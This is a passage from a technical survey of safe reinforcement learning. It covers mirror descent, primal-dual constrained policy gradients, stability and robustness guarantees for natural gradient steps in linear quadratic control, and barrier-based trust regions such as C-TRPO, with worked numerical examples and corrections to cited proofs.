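$$\frac{W}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2B\log m}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}} + \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $W$ limits the size of the regression weights and $B$ limits how fast the gradient of the log-probabilities changes. The number $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the squared error from having finite data, and $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is the squared error that remains with unlimited data, measured on the states the reference policy visits. The factor $\kappa$ is large when the training data hardly cover the directions that matter for the reference policy.

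With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100. A remaining squared error of 0.01 then allows a shortfall of 10, which more training doesn't remove. If $\kappa\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is also 0.01, the middle term alone is 100, the maximum return, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing that term to 1 would require $\kappa\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}} = 10^{-6}$. The bound also covers only the best policy of a training run, but the robot has to execute the others too.

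In practice, an algorithm can avoid the Fisher matrix by optimising the mirror descent objective directly. Given trials from the current policy, it adjusts the network weights $\theta$ to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\Big[\sum_a\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,A^{\pi_k}(s,a) - \frac1\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s),\,\pi_k(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Tomar and colleagues published this approach in 2022 as mirror descent policy optimisation, or MDPO. It takes several gradient steps on each batch of trials because the divergence pulls the policy back only from the second step on. The divergence has zero gradient at the current policy, so the first step is an ordinary policy gradient step. The divergence is a penalty with a fixed weight, so a single update can still change the policy a lot if the estimated advantages are large.

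Language-model training uses the same idea with text instead of motor commands. The state is the prompt plus the words written so far, and the action is the next word or word fragment. Huang and colleagues link policy mirror descent to a method that multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, then clips the product at a fixed size. On mathematics problems, their method improved accuracy by 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points over PPO (proximal policy optimisation, which clips only the ratio) and by 0.6 to 1.5 points over GRPO, a variant that compares several answers to the same prompt. The divergence in policy mirror descent limits how far each update moves the model. GRPO separately penalises distance from a fixed reference model, which limits total drift. Neither term measures whether the text is harmful, so a safety limit would have to be added as a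 cost.

### Adding a price for cost

The primal-dual natural policy gradient, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2020, handles a cost limit by putting a price $\lambda$ on cost. The policy takes a natural gradient step on return minus $\lambda$ times cost, and the price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. For a softmax table and a single limit $b$, an update of this kind is

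$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\,e^{\alpha\,(A^{\pi_k}(s,a) - \lambda_k A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a))}, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_k + \beta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - b)\}.$$

The first half is the exact mirror step with a different reward. The second half adjusts the price with step size $\beta$.

Bossens and Nitanda give the convergence rates in terms of the number of updates, $T$. For softmax tables, the shortfall in return and the violation of the limit both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. For general policies, the violation shrinks only in proportion to $1/T^{1/4}$, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many updates.

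"Violation" in such theorems usually means an average over training, and the update rule shows why. Each update raises the price by at least $\beta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - b)$. If the price starts at zero, adding up $K$ updates gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(J_C(\pi_k) - b\big) \le \frac{\lambda_K}{\beta K}.$$

Any proof that the price stays bounded therefore also bounds the average violation. But in this average a policy below the limit makes up for one above it. With a limit of 0.6, a robot whose expected cost alternates between 0.9 and 0.3 has an average violation of zero, although it breaks the limit at every second update. Milosevic and colleagues use a stricter measure, cost regret, which adds up only the violations:

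$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\max\{0,\ J_C(\pi_k) - b\}.$$

In the alternating case, cost regret grows by 0.3 every two updates for as long as training continues.

The two-action example produces such swings without any noise. Reward and cost are both $p$, so the mirror step adds $\alpha(1-\lambda)$ to the log-odds $y$. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal and small, the updates closely follow

$$\dot y = 1 - \lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = p - 0.6.$$

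Along this path the quantity

$$E = \log(1+e^y) - 0.6\,y + \tfrac12(\lambda-1)^2$$

is constant, because its rate of change is $(p-0.6)(1-\lambda) + (\lambda-1)(p-0.6) = 0$. The policy and the price therefore circle the solution, $p = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 1$, without approaching it.

The policy starts at $p = 0.5$ and first climbs to 0.6, because the price starts at zero and does not yet discourage the increase. Then $p$ swings between about 0.94 and 0.16 while the price swings between 0 and 2. The average of $p$ over each full cycle is exactly 0.6, so the average violation goes to zero, as the theory predicts. With $\beta = 0.1$, every cycle adds about 20 to the cost regret. Averaging the policies' occupancy measures would give a safe solution, but the robot would already have run every policy in the average.

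A later method, policy mirror descent–primal dual (PMD-PD), reduces the swings. Bossens and Nitanda review it as the starting point for their own work. It adds a multiple of the current violation to the multiplier used in the policy update, which becomes $\lambda + \beta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - b)$ instead of $\lambda$. In the example, adding a term $c\,(p-0.6)$ to the multiplier, with $c$ positive, makes $E$ fall at the rate $c\,(p-0.6)^2$, and the circle becomes a spiral into the solution. The method also penalises divergence from the previous policy instead of from a uniformly random one. The latter penalty would have kept some randomness in the final policy.

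With exact values, both errors of PMD-PD shrink as $\log T/T$, and a variant achieves zero violation while keeping the same rate. When the algorithm estimates the values from $T$ samples, the rate is roughly $1/T^{1/3}$. In the example, however, the damping starts too late to stop the policy from crossing the limit at least once. The policy is still moving upwards when it reaches 0.6, because the extra term is zero there and the Lagrange multiplier has not yet risen.

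### When the model of the robot is wrong

A policy that meets a cost limit in a simulator may break it on the robot. Jia and Lan show that if the modelled transition probabilities from each state and action are wrong by at most $\tau$ in total, a policy computed from them can fall short of the best one by an amount of order $\tau/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\tau = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 10, ignoring constant factors, on a scale with a maximum of 100.

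Bossens and Nitanda's method prepares for such errors by training the policy on the worst model in a specified set. The policy takes PMD-PD steps to improve its penalized objective. An adversary also uses mirror descent, changing the transition probabilities within the set to worsen that objective. If friction is uncertain, for example, the adversary searches for the friction that makes the robot fall most often or collect the least reward.

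The proofs need four main assumptions. Rewards and costs are bounded, the starting distribution gives every state some probability, and for every model in the set some policy meets all the limits with some margin. The set of models must also be convex and "rectangular", meaning that the adversary can choose the worst transition probabilities separately in each state. Real uncertainty seldom has this form. A floor has one coefficient of friction, but a rectangular set lets the floor be slippery in one state and sticky in the next, whichever is worse. Training against such an adversary produces cautious policies, which may earn less return because they guard against combinations that cannot occur.

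With exact values, the method converges at a rate of $1/T$ when the divergence is the squared distance, and exponentially fast when the objective also rewards randomness. From samples, the rate is about $1/T^{1/3}$, the same as without the adversary. In experiments, Bossens and Nitanda compared a version built on MDPO with robust versions of two other algorithms, one based on PPO. The MDPO version had a significantly higher penalised return, both on average and in the worst case over the models in the set. Penalised return combines return with violations, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean fewer violations.

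Robustness does not prevent violations during training, because the penalty still starts low and rises only after the policy has broken the limit. The difference is that violations are now measured in the worst model instead of the expected one. Those early violations hurt nobody if training takes place in a simulator and the robot receives only the final policy.

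## Linear control: natural gradient steps that preserve stability and robustness, from 2018

Primal-dual methods let a policy exceed its cost limit before they correct it, and trust-region methods guarantee little about how far it exceeds that limit. For machines with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, researchers have proved the much stronger result that natural gradient steps below a known size never leave the safe set, even without projection. The safe set is a set of gain matrices, which in the earliest results were those that keep the machine stable.

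### The linear quadratic regulator

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard problem in control theory. A vector $x_t$ describes how far the machine is from its target, and the controller responds in proportion:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t, \qquad u_t = -Kx_t.$$

Each step multiplies the deviation by $A - BK$, so deviations die out exactly when all eigenvalues of that matrix are smaller than 1 in absolute value. For any other gain $K$, some deviations never die out, and for most such $K$ they grow without limit. Anyone who knows $A$ and $B$ can therefore determine exactly which gains are dangerous.

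The safe set is not convex, so the projection theory of 2013 does not apply to it. In *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018) give two gain matrices that each bring any deviation to zero within three steps in a machine with three state variables. The average of the two matrices is unstable and more than doubles some deviations at every step.

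The cost to minimise is

$$C(K) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \big(x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t\big)\right],$$

with $Q$ and $R$ positive definite and the expectation over a random starting state. Two matrices determine its gradient. The first, $P_K$, gives the total cost $x^\top P_K x$ from a starting state $x$. That total is the cost of the current step plus the cost from the next state, so

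$$P_K = Q + K^\top R K + (A-BK)^\top P_K (A-BK).$$

The second, $\Sigma_K = \mathbb{E}\sum_t x_t x_t^\top$, records how far and in which directions the machine deviates. The gradient is then

$$\nabla C(K) = 2E_K\Sigma_K, \qquad E_K = (R + B^\top P_K B)K - B^\top P_K A.$$

If the policy adds Gaussian noise of fixed size to its commands, its Fisher information matrix consists of copies of $\Sigma_K$, one for each row of $K$, up to a constant. Multiplying by the inverse cancels $\Sigma_K$, and the natural gradient step is

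$$K_{k+1} = K_k - 2\alpha E_{K_k}.$$

Although $C$ is not convex, Fazel and colleagues prove that it exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times the squared length of the gradient, provided that the random initial states cover all directions. A stable gain with zero gradient is therefore optimal. From any stable initial gain, both ordinary and natural gradient descent converge to the optimal gain, and the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The proven factor is considerably better for natural gradient descent.

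### One gain, two gradients

A simple example is the system $x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t$, with one state variable, cost weights $Q = R = 1$ and a random initial state of variance 1. Without control, deviations double at each step. The control $u_t = -Kx_t$ multiplies them by $2-K$ instead, so the system is stable for $K$ between 1 and 3. The best gain is $K = 1.618$, with a cost of 4.24.

Start at $K = 1.05$, close to the edge. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 0.95, which gives

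$$P_K = \frac{1+1.05^2}{1-0.95^2} = 21.56, \qquad \Sigma_K = \frac{1}{1-0.95^2} = 10.26, \qquad E_K = -19.44.$$

| Update from $K = 1.05$ | Step size | New $K$ | Deviation multiplied by | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 0.0222 | 1.91 | 0.09 | 4.7 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.0222 | 9.9 | −7.9 | infinite |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.002 | 1.85 | 0.15 | 4.5 |
| Natural gradient | 0.0443 | 2.77 | −0.77 | 21.6 |

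With step size 0.0222, the natural gradient nearly reaches the optimum, while the ordinary gradient makes the machine highly unstable. A smaller ordinary gradient step does just as well, because with a single gain the metric can only change the length of the step. The ordinary gradient keeps the machine stable at any step size below about 0.0049.

The difference in length matters most near the edge, where $\Sigma_K$ grows without bound. From $K = 1.005$, the ordinary step size has to stay below about 0.00005, roughly a hundredth of the limit at $K = 1.05$. The largest natural step size covered by the theory falls only to 0.0025, a ninth of its value at $K = 1.05$.

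The last row of the table shows an error in the paper by Fazel and colleagues. Their proofs drop the factor 2 from the gradient, so the step size in their theorem is twice what the proofs support. In this example that step size is 0.0443, which moves $K$ from 1.05 to 2.77 and back indefinitely, with exactly the same cost at both values. *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression* (2025) states the bound with the factor restored.

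Because there is only one gain, the metric $\Sigma_K$ also comes from a fixed potential, with derivative $\psi'(K) = \operatorname{artanh}(K-2)$. This derivative goes from $-\infty$ to $\infty$ as $K$ goes from 1 to 3, so a mirror step with this potential keeps the machine stable at any step size. Barrier methods use the same property. A stable step can still lead to a very high cost. With step size 0.0222, the mirror step from $K = 1.05$ ends within two millionths of 3, where the cost is about three million.

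### Why the natural step cannot destabilise the machine

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, gave an argument that needs neither a potential nor a projection. Its LQR case is short. Use the old cost $x^\top P_K x$ as a measure of how far the machine is from rest, and ask whether it falls at every step under the new gain $K'$. Substituting $K'$ into the equation for $P_K$ gives

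$$(A-BK')^\top P_K(A-BK') - P_K = -Q - K'^\top R K' + M,$$

where

$$M = \Delta^\top E_K + E_K^\top\Delta + \Delta^\top(R+B^\top P_K B)\,\Delta$$

and $\Delta = K'-K$ is the change in the gain. For the natural step, $\Delta = -2\alpha E_K$, and therefore

$$M = -4\alpha E_K^\top E_K + 4\alpha^2 E_K^\top(R+B^\top P_K B)E_K.$$

If $\alpha \le 1/(2\|R+B^\top P_K B\|)$, the second term is at most half the size of the first. Then $M$ cannot be positive in any direction, so the measure falls at every step and the machine is stable. The new cost is no higher than the old one from any starting state. $P_K$ therefore never grows during training, so a step size that is small enough at the start stays small enough.

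The ordinary step replaces the leading term of $M$ with

$$-2\alpha\big(\Sigma_K E_K^\top E_K + E_K^\top E_K\Sigma_K\big),$$

which can be positive in some directions. For example, if $E_K = (1, 1)$ and $\Sigma_K$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 10, the leading term is $+8\alpha$ for the state $(1, -0.5)$. The argument then fails for every positive step size, because the ordinary gradient weights the two columns of $K$ differently.

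For LQR this failure is harmless, because the cost becomes infinite at the edge of the stable region, so any method that lowers it in small enough steps stays inside. Fazel and colleagues relied on this property. They thank Hu for finding a missing step in their proof, apparently the one showing that each new gain is stable.

### From stability to robustness

A stable gain may be safe only for the exact machine in the model. With $K = 1.05$, the example becomes unstable if the true coefficient is 2.06 instead of 2. Control engineers therefore also limit how strongly the machine can amplify disturbances. Add a disturbance $w_t$ to the dynamics,

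$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Dw_t,$$

and measure the response by $\sum_t (x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t)$. The H∞ norm of the controlled machine is the square root of the largest possible ratio between this response and $\sum_t \|w_t\|^2$, starting from rest. Zhang and colleagues require that $K$ be stable and that this norm be below a chosen limit $\beta$. By a classical result called the small-gain theorem, the machine then remains stable under any stable modelling error that amplifies signals by less than $1/\beta$.

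With $D = 1$, the norm in the one-gain example is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+K^2}}{1-|2-K|}.$$

It is 29 at $K = 1.05$. If $\beta = 5$, the safe set shrinks from $1 < K < 3$ to $1.33 < K < 2.47$. Every gain in this smaller set keeps the machine stable even if its coefficients 2 and 1 are off by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, provided that $\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 < 0.04$.

The cost no longer protects this boundary. The version that Zhang and colleagues analyse is

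$$-\beta^2\log\det\big(I - \beta^{-2}P_K DD^\top\big),$$

an upper bound on the average cost under random disturbances. $P_K$ now satisfies

$$P_K = Q + K^\top R K + (A-BK)^\top\tilde P_K(A-BK), \qquad \tilde P_K = P_K + P_K D(\beta^2 I - D^\top P_K D)^{-1}D^\top P_K,$$

where the extra term in $\tilde P_K$ accounts for a worst-case disturbance. At the lower edge of the safe set in the example, $K = 4/3$, $P_K$ is $25/3$ and the cost is only 10.1. An update can lower the cost and still cross the edge.

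The natural gradient still cannot cross it. A classical result, the bounded real lemma, states that a stable $K$ satisfies the limit exactly when some positive definite $P$ satisfies $\beta^2 I - D^\top P D \succ 0$ and

$$(A-BK)^\top\tilde P(A-BK) - P + Q + K^\top R K \prec 0,$$

where $\tilde P$ is computed from $P$ by the same formula, and $\succ 0$ and $\prec 0$ mean positive and negative definite. Zhang and colleagues try the old $P_K$ as the certificate for the new gain. The left side is then the same $M$ as before with $\tilde P_K$ in place of $P_K$, so it is at most $-2\alpha E_K^\top E_K$ if

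$$\alpha \le \frac{1}{2\|R + B^\top\tilde P_K B\|}.$$

This may be zero in some directions, but the lemma requires it to be strictly negative in all of them. They therefore add a small matrix $\varepsilon\bar P$ to $P_K$, chosen so that the terms for the old gain fall by $\varepsilon$ in every direction. Changing the gain adds back at most a term of order $\varepsilon^2$. For small enough $\varepsilon$ the inequality is strict, and it also shows that the new gain is stable.

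The theorem also covers the Gauss–Newton method, which further multiplies the step by $(R+B^\top\tilde P_K B)^{-1}$ and allows any step size up to $1/2$. Both methods converge to the best robust gain, although the general proof shows only that the average of $\|E_K\|^2$ over $N$ updates shrinks at a rate of $1/N$.

The metric in this natural gradient weights states as if a worst-case disturbance were acting. It therefore differs from the Fisher matrix of the machine in normal operation and is harder to estimate from trials.

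### How badly the ordinary gradient does

Nobody has shown that the ordinary gradient must break the robustness limit. Zhang and colleagues write that it is unclear whether a suitable constant step size exists. The proof that the ordinary gradient preserves the limit fails for the same reason as in LQR, and it can no longer rely on the cost becoming infinite at the boundary.

In the one-gain example with $\beta = 5$, the largest permitted natural gradient step moves the gain from $K = 1.34$ to 1.82. An ordinary gradient step with the same step size, 0.045, moves it to 6.1. An ordinary step size below about 0.01 would have been safe from there, but no single step size works for all starting gains, because the ordinary gradient grows without limit as the starting gain approaches $4/3$, even though the cost stays finite.

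Zhang and colleagues tested a three-state problem, starting at a norm only 0.001 per cent below the limit. They report that the ordinary gradient exceeded the limit even with a step size of $10^{-7}$, while the natural gradient ran safely at $10^{-4}$. Their account is inconsistent, because they also write in the same passage that all the methods converged and stayed below the limit. In several other problems, the ordinary gradient converged without trouble.

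In a second experiment, the disturbance cannot reach one of the two state variables. The ordinary gradient can then stop at any of infinitely many suboptimal gains. The natural gradient reached the best gain in all 50 runs.

They also compared their methods with HIFOO, a software package for robust control. With a limit of 3, HIFOO exceeded the limit by 0.44 on average over 100 runs, while the natural gradient never exceeded it and was more than five times faster. With a limit of 1, the natural gradient was slower (4.7 seconds against HIFOO's 1.8) because it spent over 90 per cent of its time searching at random for a robust starting gain.

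### Learning without a model

These guarantees assume exact gradients, which require knowing $A$ and $B$. Fazel and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that uses only trials. It adds random matrices of fixed size $r$ to the current gain, runs each perturbed controller, and estimates the gradient from the costs and $\Sigma_K$ from the recorded states. With enough trials, the natural gradient still converges with probability at least $1 - e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of state variables. The number of trials needed grows polynomially with the difficulty of the problem.

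For a machine with two state variables, that probability is 0.86, too low for a robot that must not fail. The perturbed controllers also have to be stable. At $K = 1.05$, any $r$ above 0.05 makes about half of the trial gains unstable, so measuring the gradient would itself destabilise the machine.

*Finite-Sample Analysis of Model-free Policy Gradient Methods for LQR with Stochastic Data* (2025) adapts the step size to the estimated cost. In the one-gain example, with exact estimates, the largest permitted step size would rise from 0.022 at $K = 1.05$ to 0.095 at the optimum. The result holds only if the errors in the estimates of the gradient and $\Sigma_K$ stay within stated limits at every update.

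Robustness is harder to preserve from samples. In *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that the $\varepsilon$ in the 2019 proof can be arbitrarily small. A new gain may then satisfy the limit by a margin so small that any estimation error would violate it. The metric also cannot be sampled directly from ordinary trials.

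Their solution, for tasks of fixed length, is a game between the controller and an opponent who chooses the disturbance. An inner loop searches for the worst disturbance against the current controller, and an outer loop updates the controller. They prove that this method converges with a finite number of samples and preserves a certain level of robustness during learning. But it requires applying nearly worst-case disturbances repeatedly, which is easier to accept in a simulator than on a robot.

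### Recent extensions and remaining assumptions

Pai, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control*, extend the theory to continuous-time problems that measure performance and robustness with different signals. They prove that every point with zero gradient is a global optimum if the disturbance reaches all state variables, which rules out traps like those in the experiment with 50 runs. They also show that the boundary of the safe set consists exactly of the gains whose norm equals the limit. These results describe the cost and the safe set, but do not by themselves guarantee that a finite step stays inside the set. *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings* (2026) studies how fast methods that use sampled costs converge when minimising the H∞ norm itself.

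*Boundary Collisions and Weak Excitation in LQR Policy-Gradient Flows* (2026) separates the tasks of making a machine stable, keeping it stable during learning, and making the learning itself robust. The theorems for exact gradients solve the second task. They require a starting gain that is stable, or robust if there is a robustness limit. In the example, $K = 1.05$ would not qualify for $\beta = 5$. The theorems also require the step size to stay within a bound that depends on the machine.

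Stability is also a limited form of safety. With one of the two stable gain matrices from Fazel and colleagues, a deviation of 1 in one state variable causes a deviation of 10 in another before it returns to zero. On a robot arm, a swing of that size could hit someone. Motor limits, contact with the floor and large tilts make real robots nonlinear, so the proofs apply only where a linear model describes the motion closely enough for the robustness limit to cover the remaining error.

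## Barriers in the divergence: C-TRPO and C3PO, 2024–2025

The stability guarantees for natural gradient steps in linear control depend on equations that few robots satisfy. Milosevic and colleagues sought a comparable guarantee for policies under a limit on expected cost. They add to the potential a term whose slope is unbounded at the cost limit. This makes the limit infinitely far away in the new divergence, so a trust region of any finite radius contains only safe policies. The exact guarantee applies to a method that cannot be run in practice, because it requires knowing the expected cost of untried policies. The practical version, constrained trust region policy optimisation (C-TRPO), estimates these costs, so its policies can exceed the limit.

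### The barrier potential

The conditional entropy, which is the potential behind TRPO, keeps action probabilities positive but ignores cost. The new potential adds a barrier:

$$\Phi(\omega) = \sum_{s,a}\omega(s,a)\log\pi_\omega(a \mid s) + \beta\,\phi\big(b - J_C(\pi_\omega)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive weight and $\phi$ is a convex function on the positive numbers, such as $-\log x$ or $x\log x$. Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure $\omega$, so the potential remains convex.

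Write $m = b - J_C(\pi)$ for the margin that a policy $\pi$ has left, and $m'$ for the margin of $\pi'$. The Bregman divergence of a sum is the sum of the divergences, which gives

$$D_\Phi(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\pi'(\cdot \mid s))\big] + \beta\big[\phi(m) - \phi(m') - \phi'(m')(m-m')\big].$$

For the logarithmic barrier, the second bracket is $m/m' - 1 - \log(m/m')$. The exact trust region contains every $\pi$ with $D_\Phi(\pi_k,\pi) \le \delta$, so $m$ is the current policy's margin and $m'$ is the candidate's. As $m'$ shrinks to zero, $m/m'$ grows without bound, so the candidate leaves the trust region before it reaches the cost limit.

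In the earlier example of a two-action policy, the expected reward and cost are both $p$, and the cost limit is 0.6. Starting from $p = 0.5$ with $\beta = 1$, a trust region of radius 0.01 extends up to about $p = 0.513$. With a radius of 1, it extends to 0.568, still below the limit. Without the barrier, a radius of 1 would allow $p$ to rise to 0.965.

The second derivative of the potential supplies the metric. In the policy's parameters, with $a = \nabla J_C(\theta)$ the gradient of expected cost, it is

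$$G(\theta) = F(\theta) + \beta\,\phi''(m)\, a a^\top.$$

For $-\log x$, $\phi''(m)$ is $1/m^2$. At $p = 0.5$ the margin $m$ is 0.1, so the barrier term adds 100 to the metric, raising it from 4 to 104. With a step size of 1, the natural gradient update shrinks from 0.25, which would have broken the limit, to about 0.01.

The paper's condition on $\phi$, repeated in both main theorems, has a sign error. It requires the slope $\phi'(x)$ to go to $+\infty$ as $x$ falls to zero, which is impossible for a convex function because its slope never rises as $x$ decreases. The slopes of the paper's own examples, $-1/x$ and $1 + \log x$, both go to $-\infty$. The proofs use only the fact that the slope is unbounded, so the theorems hold once the sign is corrected.

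### How the barrier bends a step

The extra term in the metric has rank one, so it is easy to invert. Let $g$ be the gradient of expected return, and as in CPO let $r = g^\top F^{-1}a$ and $s = a^\top F^{-1}a$. If $F$ is invertible, the natural gradient is

$$G^{-1}g = F^{-1}(g - \nu a), \qquad \nu = \frac{\kappa r}{1+\kappa s}, \qquad \kappa = \beta\,\phi''(m).$$

The barrier therefore penalizes cost with weight $\nu$. Far from the limit, $\kappa$ is small and the step is almost the ordinary natural policy gradient step. At the limit, $\kappa$ is infinite and the weight is $r/s$, which is also the weight CPO uses for a policy exactly on its limit. Steps with that weight leave the expected cost unchanged to first order. CPO's weight is zero until its trust region reaches the limit, whereas the barrier's weight rises gradually, so the search turns to run alongside the boundary before reaching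 it.

The metric resists movement away from the limit as strongly as movement towards it. If a better policy would also have a lower cost, $r$ and the price are both negative, and the barrier slows the improvement. This probably explains why, as Milosevic and colleagues report, C-TRPO can get stuck at the limit when training starts with an unsafe policy.

### Guarantees in continuous time

The theorems concern the natural gradient flow

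$$\dot\theta = G(\theta)^+\,\nabla J(\theta),$$

with $G^+$ a pseudo-inverse. Theorem 4.4 states that a flow that starts in the safe set never leaves it. It assumes exact gradients and a policy class that can represent every policy and change it in every direction, as a softmax table can. The start must also be strictly inside the limit, since the barrier is undefined elsewhere.

The two-action example shows the argument. The dual coordinate, which is the slope of the potential, is

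$$y = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{0.6-p}.$$

The return is linear in $p$, so $y$ rises at a constant rate and equals $10 + t$ at time $t$. Since $y$ would have to become infinite for $p$ to reach 0.6, $p$ never reaches it in finite time. Without the barrier, the flow crosses 0.6 at time 0.41. For larger problems, the proof applies the same reasoning to occupancy measures, in which return is always linear.

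Safety alone doesn't seem to require such a rich policy class. The formula for $G^{-1}g$ implies that the margin changes at the rate

$$\dot m = -\frac{r}{1+\kappa s}.$$

With the logarithmic barrier, $\kappa = \beta/m^2$, so the margin falls at a rate of at most $(r/\beta s)\,m^2$. If $r/s$ stays bounded, the margin cannot reach zero in finite time. A neural network could keep $r/s$ bounded if $F$ is invertible and the cost gradient does not vanish near the limit.

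Theorem 4.5 states that, under the same assumptions, the return converges to that of the best safe policy. The proof requires that the flow can move in any direction through the convex set of occupancy measures. Shared weights in a network restrict this movement, so training can settle on a poor policy, as it can without a cost limit.

If several safe policies tie for the best return, the flow ends at the one with the smallest divergence from the initial policy. That policy stays strictly within every limit it can without lowering the return. With the logarithmic barrier, the divergence is infinite for every policy exactly on a limit, so minimizing it can identify an endpoint on a limit only for barriers that stay finite there, such as $x\log x$.

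Milosevic and colleagues illustrate the theorems on a problem with two states and two actions. None of the paths from ten safe starting policies crossed the limit, even with $\beta = 0.01$. A larger $\beta$ kept the paths further from it.

A finite natural gradient step can cross the limit because it keeps the metric fixed at its starting value. From $p = 0.5$, where the metric is 104, any step size above 10.4 crosses. A mirror step uses the potential itself, so it cannot cross. Even with step size 100, it ends at 0.591.

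Milosevic and Scherf extend the barrier geometry from linear limits to any limit that is a convex function of the occupancy measure, and to objectives that are not sums of rewards. They illustrate this on a grid of 25 squares, where the goal is to make two policies as different as possible while keeping their mixture close to an initial policy that avoids certain squares. Their method came close to the optimum, but they did not test it on anything larger.

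### Why the optimum stays in place

An older way to use a barrier is to add it to the objective, and maximise

$$J(\pi) + \mu\log\big(b - J_C(\pi)\big)$$

for a fixed positive $\mu$. This also keeps an exact method inside the limit, but it moves the optimum. In the two-action example, the derivative of $p + \mu\log(0.6-p)$ is zero at $p = 0.6 - \mu$. With $\mu = 0.1$, the best policy under the penalty is the starting policy, $p = 0.5$, although $p = 0.6$ is allowed and earns more. Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), a method from 2020, uses a logarithmic barrier of this kind. *CSPO* notes that it needs a safe starting policy and yields suboptimal solutions in practice.

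A barrier in the divergence has no such effect, because the divergence is always measured from the *current* policy, even as that policy approaches the limit. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the current policy. The barrier can shorten the next step and change its direction, but it cannot stop the policy at a point where a safe improvement exists.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, describe the connection between the two uses. At time $t$, the flow is at the policy that maximises

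$$J(\pi) - \frac1t\, D_\Phi(\pi,\pi_0).$$

(The paper prints a plus sign, which would reward distance from the start.) The flow therefore follows what optimisation researchers call the central path, the curve of solutions to a series of penalised problems as the penalty weight falls to zero. Solving the problem with a fixed penalty gives a point partway along this path.

The barrier determines how quickly the flow approaches the limit. With $-\log x$, the margin in the example shrinks roughly as $1/t$ and is 0.067 at time 5, while with $x\log x$ it shrinks exponentially and is 0.001 at the same time. An engineer who wants the margin to last longer would prefer $-\log x$, but it yields less reward during training.

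### From the exact region to C-TRPO

To decide whether a candidate lies in the exact trust region, an algorithm needs the candidate's expected cost. C-TRPO predicts the change in cost from recorded trials, as CPO does. If $A$ is this predicted change and $m$ the current margin, the barrier part of the surrogate divergence is

$$\Psi(A) = \phi(m-A) - \phi(m) + \phi'(m)\,A,$$

and it is infinite if $A$ exceeds $m$. The surrogate reverses the order of the policies, with the candidate now first. Near the current policy this makes no difference, since both versions have the same matrix of second derivatives, $F + \beta\phi''(m)aa^\top$. C-TRPO puts that matrix in place of $F$ in TRPO's step, and its line search checks the surrogate instead of the ordinary divergence. This takes no more computation than CPO and avoids its separate linear constraint.

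At the limit, however, the reversal matters. Milosevic and colleagues used $\phi(x) = x\log x$ in their experiments because it performed better than the alternatives. For this choice,

$$\Psi(A) = A - (m-A)\log\frac{m}{m-A},$$

which tends to $m$ as $A$ approaches $m$. The surrogate thus assigns a finite distance to the limit, and a small one if the margin is small. In the example, with $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the trust region reaches all the way to 0.6 once $p$ is above about 0.590. C-TRPO could then step exactly onto the limit, like CPO. The exact divergence is infinite there for both barriers, and so is the surrogate with the logarithmic one. The paper's proof that C-TRPO approaches CPO as $\beta$ goes to zero assumes an infinite surrogate at the limit, although its conclusion doesn't depend on this.

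The barrier also changes the size of the steps. From $p = 0.5$ and before the line search, the step is 0.071 without a barrier, 0.038 with $x\log x$ and 0.014 with the logarithm. If the true margin is 0.02 but the estimate from the trials is 0.07, the $x\log x$ step is about 0.03 and breaks the limit, while the logarithmic step is about 0.01 and does not. No barrier helps if the estimate is bad enough, because the barrier acts on the estimated margin.

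The $x\log x$ barrier also depends on the units of cost. Measuring costs in cents instead of euros makes it a hundred times as strong for the same $\beta$. The logarithmic barrier does not change, because it depends only on the fraction of the margin that a step uses.

Milosevic and colleagues bound C-TRPO's worst constraint violation with CPO's formula, replacing $\delta$ with $\delta - \beta\Psi$, the part of the radius that the barrier leaves for the ordinary divergence. They describe this bound as higher than CPO's, but the smaller radius makes it lower. The reduction is modest because the bound grows with the square root of the radius. The barrier would have to use up 99 per cent of $\delta$ to make the bound ten times smaller. CPO's bound exceeded the highest possible cost at common settings, so C-TRPO's is unlikely to be informative there either. Milosevic and colleagues leave the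 effect of finite samples to later work.

### Recovery and hysteresis

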